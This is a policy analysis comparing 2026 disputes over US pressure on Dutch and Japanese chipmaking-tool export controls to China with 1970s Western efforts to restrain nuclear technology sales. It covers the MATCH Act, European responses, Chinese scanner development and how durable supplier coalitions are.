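The MATCH Act made the pressure public and attached a deadline and a penalty. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to oppose it, the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short period. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying that export control "works best when countries cooperate out of conviction". He called the trade part of the core of the Dutch economy and its "earning capacity", and said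 that decisions about it were for the Dutch to make.

Sjoerdsma shared American concerns about technology reaching military users, van Gerven reports, but objected to "cooperation by force". He also said that existing cooperation did not rest on coercion, which is hard to reconcile with a 2023 American rule that required US licences for some of ASML's older scanners. But a minister defending his country's controls has good reason to call them voluntary, and a bill that threatens a whole country is a much more visible form of pressure than a licensing rule.

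The Dutch had also recently seen that acting under American pressure could do economic damage. CSIS says that pressure connected with a US rule on the subsidiaries of restricted companies helped bring about the Dutch intervention at Nexperia, a maker of older chips, in 2025. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages stopped work at Honda factories in Mexico.

The Dutch objected more strongly in November, when Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence legislation. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, Quell reports. By then the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

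The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) notes that it is unusual for Dutch members to address another country's legislature so directly. Their foreign trade committee recalled the two countries' long friendship and warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion. The motion behind the letter had broad support, but it asked Congress to reject the bill only "in this form", which did not rule out a milder version.

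The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members also objected on strategic grounds, because they thought the United States would undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect. ASML's finance chief had similarly said in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Lind and Mastanduno's work gives this argument some independent support, but the argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling.

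### European support and Pax Silica

Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, took the dispute to the rest of Europe. In Paris on 2 December he called the bill unilateral and "extremely unwise". Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) adds that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, did not name the United States but called for solidarity with any EU member under economic pressure. Two days later Jetten said his cabinet would also write to Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) quotes him as saying Europe should decide its own economic future.

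Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had already backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Germany has an industrial stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss complained of a disproportionate burden on European companies. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

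Chinese state media have an interest in publicising a quarrel among Western allies, but Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) also reports that Šefčovič defended European controls as effective and said there was "no leakage". That claim is hard to test, and it does not address the American complaint, which is mostly about sales that European rules allow. The two sides disagreed less about the purpose of the controls. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU shared the American security aim while warning against coercive measures.

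The Netherlands has more European support than West Germany had in 1977. France, Britain and the Netherlands all had doubts about the nuclear sale to Brazil, so West Germany could not turn its complaint about American methods into a common European position. The present coalition has not yet faced a comparable test. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels was considering countermeasures, which could cost members that have no toolmakers to protect.

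During the dispute, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. Sjoerdsma signed up on the same June visit during which he lobbied against the MATCH Act. The government had decided early that it wanted to join but waited until the EU was on board. According to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), members sign a non-binding declaration and take on no compulsory payments or export restrictions.

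The Dutch therefore gave up little by joining, so their decision is weak evidence of good relations. It does fit their claim that they object to compulsion, not to working with the United States. West Germany behaved similarly in the 1970s. Schmidt warned Vance that governments would not join the suppliers' group if Washington offended them, but his own government stayed in it and adopted the common guidelines.

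### Japan's public tone

Japanese ministers have spoken more mildly about the chip controls. In 2023 Yasutoshi Nishimura denied having any particular country in mind and played down the effect on companies. In October 2026 Ryosei Akazawa, by then the trade minister, praised an American chip plant that Japan is helping to fund under the two countries' tariff agreement (Tuoi Tre News, *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge*, 2026). Akazawa was talking about investment, so his praise doesn't show whether Tokyo accepts American control over Japanese tools.

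Japan was also in a sharper dispute with China that year. In June Beijing put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). In September Tokyo protested against Chinese limits on exports of a chemical used in chipmaking (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). Under that pressure, Japan has reason to avoid a public quarrel with its main military ally. It also has no equivalent of the EU to share the political consequences of objecting.

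Japan's mild tone does not mean that it agrees. Tokyo Electron was still servicing tools at advanced Chinese factories in June 2026, two years after American officials asked for limits on such work. CSIS expects concerns about sovereignty in Japan as well as in the Netherlands, and thinks that President Trump's remarks about Japan have made closer cooperation harder to defend there. Japan's toolmakers have much the same commercial reasons to object as ASML. They can also complain privately to the trade ministry, because it issues their licences.

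In the 1970s, too, American officials worried about Japanese resentment. Michael Armacost, an Asia specialist on Carter's staff, thought it was unfair to make Japan give up reprocessing at home after Washington had tacitly accepted the German sale to Brazil. He thought the demand would look like "gross discrimination against a close ally".

### The grievances and the American answers

| Grievance | West Germany | Netherlands and EU | American answer |
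|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Jobs and the survival of an export industry | ASML's business and Dutch earning capacity | 1977: preventing a nuclear catastrophe comes first. 2026: US firms already bear these losses |
| Lost authority | Third parties may not decide whether Bonn keeps its treaties | Each country should set its own export rules | 1977: Carter denied imposing his will on reprocessing. 2026: allies can avoid US controls by adopting their own |
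| Distrust of motives | Private claims that US firms wanted the business | Public claims that the bill disadvantages Europe | 1977: US firms could not sell sensitive plants either. 2026: sponsors openly want equal terms for US firms |

Lost sales and lost authority are clearly grievances in both cases. The third grievance, that Washington used security as a pretext, is harder to compare. Sjoerdsma said the bill would put Europe at a disadvantage, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), but he was complaining about the bill's effects, not accusing Washington of using a pretext. German officials mostly made that accusation in letters and closed meetings that historians learned about decades later, and Dutch officials may also be making it in private.

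The Dutch would have more reason to suspect American motives than the Germans had, because the MATCH Act's sponsors are open about their commercial aims. But no American company makes scanners like ASML's, so none could take its Chinese orders. Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM compete more directly with American toolmakers, and limits on their sales would deny them income that their American rivals have already lost.

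The allies find the American answer on authority the least convincing. A government that adopts matching controls to escape American ones keeps the power to issue licences but has little choice in how to use it. CSIS also argues that neither ally can legally control goods outside the Wassenaar list. That seems too strong, since both governments adopted national lists of chipmaking tools in 2023. Still, a government can be willing to change its own rules and object to another country deciding when.

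### Whether the complaints changed policy

German complaints changed American behaviour more than American aims. Carter stopped pressing Schmidt in public for a while and invited other countries to join a study of safer fuel cycles. But his officials still hoped to alter the Brazilian agreement in October 1977, and he criticised it again on a visit to Brazil in March 1978.

Resentment made it harder for the West German government to give up the signed contract, because Schmidt had tied his prestige to it. The government still made the declaration on future exports, after Carter had lowered his tone. That order of events supports Genscher's advice that West Germany would concede more if the pressure were less visible, although French pressure and the doubts of Genscher's own diplomats are also plausible causes of the declaration.

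Kissinger warned in 1976 that if allied suppliers would not follow the United States voluntarily, it would have to coerce them or put its non-proliferation policy at risk. He advised against any strategy that led to that choice. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt thought that cutting off the allies' nuclear fuel would be the "death knell for NATO". Sjoerdsma's argument that allies should cooperate out of conviction is close to Kissinger's, but the MATCH Act's sponsors have concluded that allies who are slow to follow need a deadline.

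Dutch complaints have had no clear effect on the bill. The replacement text of April 2026 gave allies more time and softened the ban on servicing, but the published record doesn't show whether Dutch lobbying was the reason, and later versions went back to 150 days. Schmidt could complain directly to Carter, the president who had angered him, and Carter could answer with a conciliatory letter. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, but the bill came from Congress, and Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) considered it almost certain to pass as long as it was tied to the defence budget.

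Despite the complaints, the Dutch government has not loosened its own rules. Jetten argues that the existing agreements are sufficient, and his cabinet points out that Dutch export controls are among the strictest in Europe. The cabinet's case against the MATCH Act depends on keeping those controls strict, because any visible loosening would help the bill's supporters.

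## How durable each arrangement has been

Suppliers can keep refusing to sell a technology long after the buyer has obtained it elsewhere, so whether the restraint lasted and whether it worked are separate questions. West Germany and France largely kept their promises on reprocessing plants, but Brazil and Pakistan learned to enrich uranium anyway. The Dutch and Japanese chip controls have widened since 2023, and China has begun making its own immersion scanners, so far in very small numbers.

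### The suppliers' promises after 1978

West Germany never licensed another reprocessing plant for export. France made one large exception in 1987, when a French engineering company agreed to supply technology for Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Japan belonged to the NPT, accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites and already had a smaller French-designed plant, so the sale had little in common with the earlier one to Pakistan.

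The promises soon became easy to keep. Few reactors were ordered after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and in 1989 West German utilities abandoned the reprocessing plant they were building at home. By then few German firms had any reason to ask for an export licence. The promises held when American pressure eased under President Reagan, though no wealthy, insistent customer ever tested them.

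The suppliers' group did much less. After publishing its guidelines in 1978, it held no full meeting for 13 years, and its members kept competing for sales. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant over a cheaper Canadian offer that came with stricter safeguards. The guidelines were supposed to prevent this kind of bidding contest, and they classed heavy-water plants as sensitive.

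The Gulf War of 1991 revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret enrichment programme that had relied heavily on ordinary industrial imports and had bought centrifuge designs from German engineers. West Germany had kept its promise on reprocessing but had policed its smaller exporters badly. The suppliers met at The Hague in March 1991 and agreed in Warsaw the next year to control dual-use goods such as special steels and precision machine tools. They also agreed to sell reactors and other nuclear items only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, a condition West Germany had adopted for its own new exports in 1990.

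In September 2008 the group exempted India from that condition. The United States, which had founded the group in response to India's 1974 test, pushed the exemption through despite the doubts of several smaller members, including the Netherlands. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants and to continue its moratorium on testing. China then used an older contract to justify selling more reactors to Pakistan.

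India's exemption damaged the rule on reactors more than the restraint on sensitive plants. In 2011 the group replaced its vague request for restraint with criteria for enrichment and reprocessing sales. One criterion excludes India because it requires the buyer to belong to the NPT. The suppliers took 33 years to adopt this condition, which would have ruled out the Brazilian sale.

### What Brazil and Pakistan obtained anyway

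Brazil got one working reactor, Angra II, from the German contract by 2000. According to the Wilson Center, it supplied about 2.5 percent of the country's energy production in 2011, when its sister plant, Angra III, was still under construction. Brazil also built a fuel fabrication plant and a small jet-nozzle plant, which it abandoned, but it never built the reprocessing plant.

The enrichment technology Brazil uses today came from its unsafeguarded parallel programme. The Wilson Center says the programme sought material and know-how on an international "bazaar", with help from Argentina, Iraq and China, and that its aims included a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. The navy first enriched uranium with centrifuges in 1982, the government announced this in 1987, and a commercial plant opened in 2006. Brazil had first tried to buy centrifuges from the University of Göttingen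 in 1953–54, but the United States had the shipment seized. Denial therefore delayed Brazil by nearly three decades, though Brazil did not work seriously on the problem for most of that time.

Brazil gave up the option of building a bomb for reasons that had little to do with its suppliers. The military left power in 1985. In 1990 a civilian president closed a shaft dug for nuclear tests, and the next year Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's plants. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

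Pakistan's main route to the bomb was centrifuge enrichment, which did not depend on the French plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistani agents bought the parts in Europe, where export lists covered complete plants much better than components. A Dutch firm sold them thousands of special-steel tubes, and they ordered electrical inverters in Britain before the government there controlled their export.

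Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It did not separate significant amounts of plutonium until about 2000. The French withdrawal of 1978 probably delayed the plutonium route by two decades but seems to have delayed the bomb very little.

South Korea has built neither kind of plant. Cleary reviewed US attempts to stop fuel-making in four countries, including these three, and found that a government was most likely to give it up if it considered its ties with Washington vital and thought fuel-making would endanger those ties. South Korea fits this pattern well. Pakistan's ties with Washington were weaker, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan at least as much as Pakistan needed American aid.

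### How the chip controls widened and leaked

Both allies have added to their 2023 lists of controlled chipmaking tools, and neither has publicly removed a type of tool. But the United States has pressed for more controls throughout, so it is impossible to say whether the allies would keep their rules if it stopped.

The allies have also refused for at least two years to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing advanced tools in China. The Biden administration failed to end this work, and the second Trump administration raised the matter again in early 2025, as Lind and Mastanduno note in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, but the servicing continued.

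Much of China's progress under the controls has relied on equipment it bought legally. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML scanners that Chinese firms stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, puts Chinese imports at about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That figure must cover only some DUV machines, such as immersion scanners, because ASML sold about twice that many DUV machines in 2024 alone, and China was its largest market.

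Other gains involve evasion. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports that Chinese factories are upgrading older DUV scanners through the grey market, which would weaken the Dutch limits on upgrades. According to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the leading Chinese DUV scanner contained Zeiss lenses of a type sold only to ASML. If the report is right, someone diverted the lenses or took them out of ASML machines.

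In the most ambitious case, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-run project with heavy involvement from Huawei had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The project used parts salvaged from old ASML machines and others bought second-hand through chains of intermediaries. People in the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

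As in the Khan case, people who had worked for a Dutch high-technology firm or its contractor carried the know-how to the buyer. But Pakistan could reproduce a centrifuge with a few thousand parts of each kind and a patient purchasing network, whereas an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. Salvaged parts may be enough to build a prototype, but they cannot supply the number of scanners a chip industry needs.

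### Chinese scanners

In July 2026 Reuters and The Information reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion DUV scanners. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* reported that the company planned to make five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five by the end of July, and that a factory had begun testing them for 28-nanometre production.

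Aishengna's target of twenty machines for 2027 is only 15 percent of ASML's output, but it is nearly half of what China was buying each year. That assumes the figure of 180 imports refers to immersion scanners, which would mean about 45 a year. The machines will be slower and less accurate than ASML's, at least at first, but Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center told Reuters that for Chinese customers "it may be this or nothing".

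Claims from SMEE, the older Chinese scanner maker, deserve more caution. In November 2026 it said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for printing chips were domestic and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high domestic share does not measure how well a machine prints. The AI Futures Project found that SMEE's scanners had sold mainly for packaging finished chips, and that a 90-nanometre model it first built in 2011 had never sold commercially.

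China is much further behind in EUV. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and said that mass production was three to five years away (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's first production EUV scanners needed about 250 watts. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls were pointless.

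The AI Futures Project tried to use ASML's history to estimate when China would begin large-scale commercial production of immersion DUV scanners good enough for 7-nanometre chips and EUV scanners good enough for 5-nanometre chips.

One method starts from the project's judgement that the best Chinese immersion prototype of 2025 was about equal to ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a scanner capable of 7-nanometre work, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took 11 to produce such chips commercially. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The other method counts from the start of each industry. TSMC's 7-nanometre production came 30 years after the first DUV research scanner appeared in 1988. Adding 30 years to 2002, when the Chinese toolmaker SMEE was founded, gives 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV scanners that ASML and SMEE sold, in 1991 and 2011, gives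 2038.

| Method | Immersion DUV for 7-nanometre chips | EUV for 5-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Matching current machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| Counting from the start of the industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |

In September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS expected China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). This looked more optimistic, but not every immersion scanner is good enough for 7-nanometre chips, and UBS placed China's technology at about ASML's 2004 level, slightly lower than the AI Futures Project did. UBS also thought EUV unlikely within a decade. Aishengna's 28-nanometre tests are compatible with both forecasts.

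China may develop chipmaking tools faster than ASML did. ASML had to discover which approaches worked, whereas Chinese engineers can read about them, take apart the machines they own and use state money that does not require an early profit. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up the software and simulation work, but cannot estimate by how much. However, China lacks suppliers as experienced as Zeiss, and its chipmakers have often avoided domestic scanners when they could get ASML's.

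### Etching, deposition and the rest of the factory

China has replaced more foreign tools in the other steps. Before US restrictions hit the memory maker YMTC in 2022, about half its equipment came from American suppliers. TrendForce reports that by September 2026 YMTC was moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese tools. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chip factory equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, which gives local toolmakers a large home market to learn in.

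James (2026) wrote in August, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. A comparison with Lam Research or Applied Materials would show much more. Still, TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) found in July that Chinese gains in older processes were eroding the revenue of Western and Japanese toolmakers, while ASML faced no near-term threat.

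China's gains in toolmaking make a common allied policy harder to maintain. China cannot yet replace the machine that the Dutch are being asked to withhold. Japanese firms that make etching or cleaning tools have a better argument for relaxing the rules, because a Chinese competitor may be able to supply what they withhold.

### What could hold suppliers together

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) explains the spread of nuclear technology largely by competition among suppliers. Without a cartel, having more suppliers increases competition, and buyers can play one off against another. Brazil did this when it turned from Westinghouse to West Germany, and Argentina did it in 1979. Among chipmaking tools, China has made the least progress with EUV scanners, which one firm sells, and more with etching and deposition tools, which several firms sell. That fits the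 theory, but a machine that only one company can build is also unusually hard to copy, so the difference may be due to the difficulty of the technology rather than the number of suppliers.

The number of suppliers can also grow when buyers develop their own equipment. Killian (2026) writes in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that the Aishengna machines could mark the start of a second semiconductor supply chain. Brazil's centrifuges served only Brazil, but a Chinese scanner good enough to export would give every other restricted buyer an alternative to ASML.

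The two cases differ most in superpower cooperation. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that nuclear weapons stayed rare because the United States and the Soviet Union, having learned early that proliferation disrupted their alliances, colluded to coerce states that would not comply. This was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily under a grand bargain. Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on the superpowers' reactions to states that refused to join the NPT or broke its terms. They concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, an effect earlier studies had doubted.

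The German-Brazilian affair supports the view that nuclear supplier restraint depended on superpower cooperation, since Moscow and Washington made the same objection to Bonn within weeks of each other. The failure in Pakistan supports it too. The United States resumed aid to Pakistan in 1981, once the superpowers were fighting a proxy war in Afghanistan, and mostly tolerated Pakistan's enrichment programme.

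Gheorghe argues that restraint also depends on the distribution of power. According to her abstract, the great powers are best able to limit nuclear transfers when one of them dominates, and least able when there are several. The suppliers tightened their rules in 1992, just after the Soviet collapse, which fits the theory well. The 2008 exemption for India fits badly, because the United States used its influence to loosen the rules even though its dominance made restraint possible.

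Neither theory gives much reason to expect the chip coalition to last. Gheorghe counts China among the great powers that restrain the nuclear market, but in the chip market China is the buyer that the controls target, so the United States cannot collude with it. The Soviet Union helped restrain West Germany in 1977, but Russia now blocks updates to the Wassenaar list. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that great-power rivalry was eroding even the nuclear regime.

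A shared norm and a treaty bargain also supported nuclear restraint. Almost every state has joined the NPT, including France and China in 1992. A government that sold a reprocessing plant to a suspect buyer today would expect criticism from most of the world. The treaty also gave buyers something in return for complying. It did not stop Pakistan, which never signed, but it left only a few countries to coerce.

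There is no comparable norm against China having immersion scanners. When the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, discussed export controls in Beijing on 25 November 2026, he stressed his country's right to decide for itself, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. China gains nothing by going without the machines, so it has good reason to keep seeking them.

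Washington has, however, begun to offer suppliers a bargain. Just Security points to a US trade agreement that gives Taiwan better access to the American market and obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own law. Japan could accept a similar agreement, but the Netherlands would find it harder because the EU negotiates trade agreements for all its members.

China has far more capacity to develop substitutes than Brazil or Pakistan had, but it also needs to produce far more. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a small, inefficient enrichment plant can completely defeat nuclear export restrictions. A country that wants to compete in AI needs millions of advanced chips at a tolerable cost, so the same amount of leakage does much less damage to the chip controls.

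Chipmaking technology ages quickly, which both helps and hurts the chip controls. Centrifuge designs that Khan took in the 1970s were still useful to Iran, Libya and North Korea decades later, because the uranium a bomb needs has not changed. TSMC, by contrast, began producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones. If the AI Futures Project is right, China will reach large-scale 7-nanometre production on its own scanners some 15 years after TSMC did with ASML's. But to keep up, officials have to revise the list of advanced tools every year or two, and each time they have to ask the allies for another concession. The nuclear suppliers could leave their guidelines unchanged for 13 years without the guidelines becoming obsolete.

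The Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that a servicing ban would matter more than a sales ban because installed scanners age. Even if ChinaTalk is right to doubt how much China depends on foreign engineers, the Dutch keep some leverage over machines they have already sold, much as Washington had leverage over Brazil's first reactor through its fuel supply.

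### How the legal forms affect durability

The nuclear suppliers published common guidelines, the chip allies have separate national rules, and the MATCH Act would let Washington impose its own.

| | Nuclear guidelines | Dutch and Japanese rules | MATCH Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a sale | The supplier's government | The supplier's government | The United States as well, if the ally does not match its controls |
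| How the rules change | All members agree | Each government amends its list; the EU amends the common list | The US government acts under the law |
| Easiest way to weaken them | An exemption, or a supplier's own reading of the text | More generous licensing | A US waiver, a deal with China or expiry after five years |

The nuclear suppliers' guidelines were weak but durable. They stayed in force on paper during the years when the suppliers held no meetings, so in 1991 the group could build on a text that all its members had accepted. The requirement for unanimity slowed improvements, but it also protected the existing terms until 2008, when the group exempted India after a campaign by the United States, its most powerful member.

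National rules can be tightened or loosened more quickly. A Dutch minister can extend the controls almost overnight, as in September 2024, or issue more licences without changing the order. Controls on the newer immersion scanners are more secure now that the scanners are on the EU's list, because the Dutch government cannot remove them alone. No similar arrangement ties Dutch rules to Japanese ones. If one government relaxed its licensing, the other might learn of it only from a competitor's sales.

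If the United States compelled allied firms to follow its rules, that would close the gap for as long as Washington wanted it closed. Washington may not always want that, since it eased controls on an Nvidia chip in 2025 during trade talks with Beijing. Compelled firms would also have a reason to design American parts out of their machines, though this would take many years for most modern equipment. Just Security argues that the allies would do better to adopt matching national rules, because firms would then be obeying their own governments and China could not invoke its April 2026 regulations against foreign jurisdiction. Beijing could still retaliate under some other law.

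### Signs of strengthening or failure

The outcome of the MATCH Act will be the most visible sign of the coalition's strength, but a poor test by itself. IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against the act in Washington on 9 and 10 December 2026. If it passes and the allies match its controls, the coalition will be stricter, but its members won't necessarily be more willing to restrict exports. It would be better evidence of strength if the Netherlands or Japan adopted a control without facing an American deadline, particularly on servicing or on named Chinese factories. A common list published by both governments would also be good evidence, as would a German or Dutch prosecution over the Zeiss lenses.

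Dutch export limits will face their hardest commercial test in the next chipmaking slump, when ASML is no longer sold out. The company makes up about a quarter of the value of the Amsterdam stock exchange, according to the Takshashila Institution, and the Dutch government has committed €2.5 billion to infrastructure that will help keep it in the country. If the government still grants few licences for China when ASML has idle capacity, Dutch restraint will have lasted through commercial conditions in which West Germany's was never tested.

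The controls on chipmaking tools would most likely fail through a quiet rise in export approvals, which outsiders would probably see first in ASML's shipments of older immersion scanners. An American decision to trade the controls away in a deal with Beijing would do more damage, because the allies could then hardly justify their losses.

Denial could also fail even if every supplier honours its commitments, because China could build its own scanners. The AI Futures Project advises paying more attention to whether Chinese scanners are producing real wafers in factories than to announcements. Repeat orders from SMIC for Aishengna's machines would be a stronger signal than a new prototype. Commercial 7-nanometre production on those machines before 2030 would mean that the forecasts based on ASML's history had greatly underestimated China's pace.
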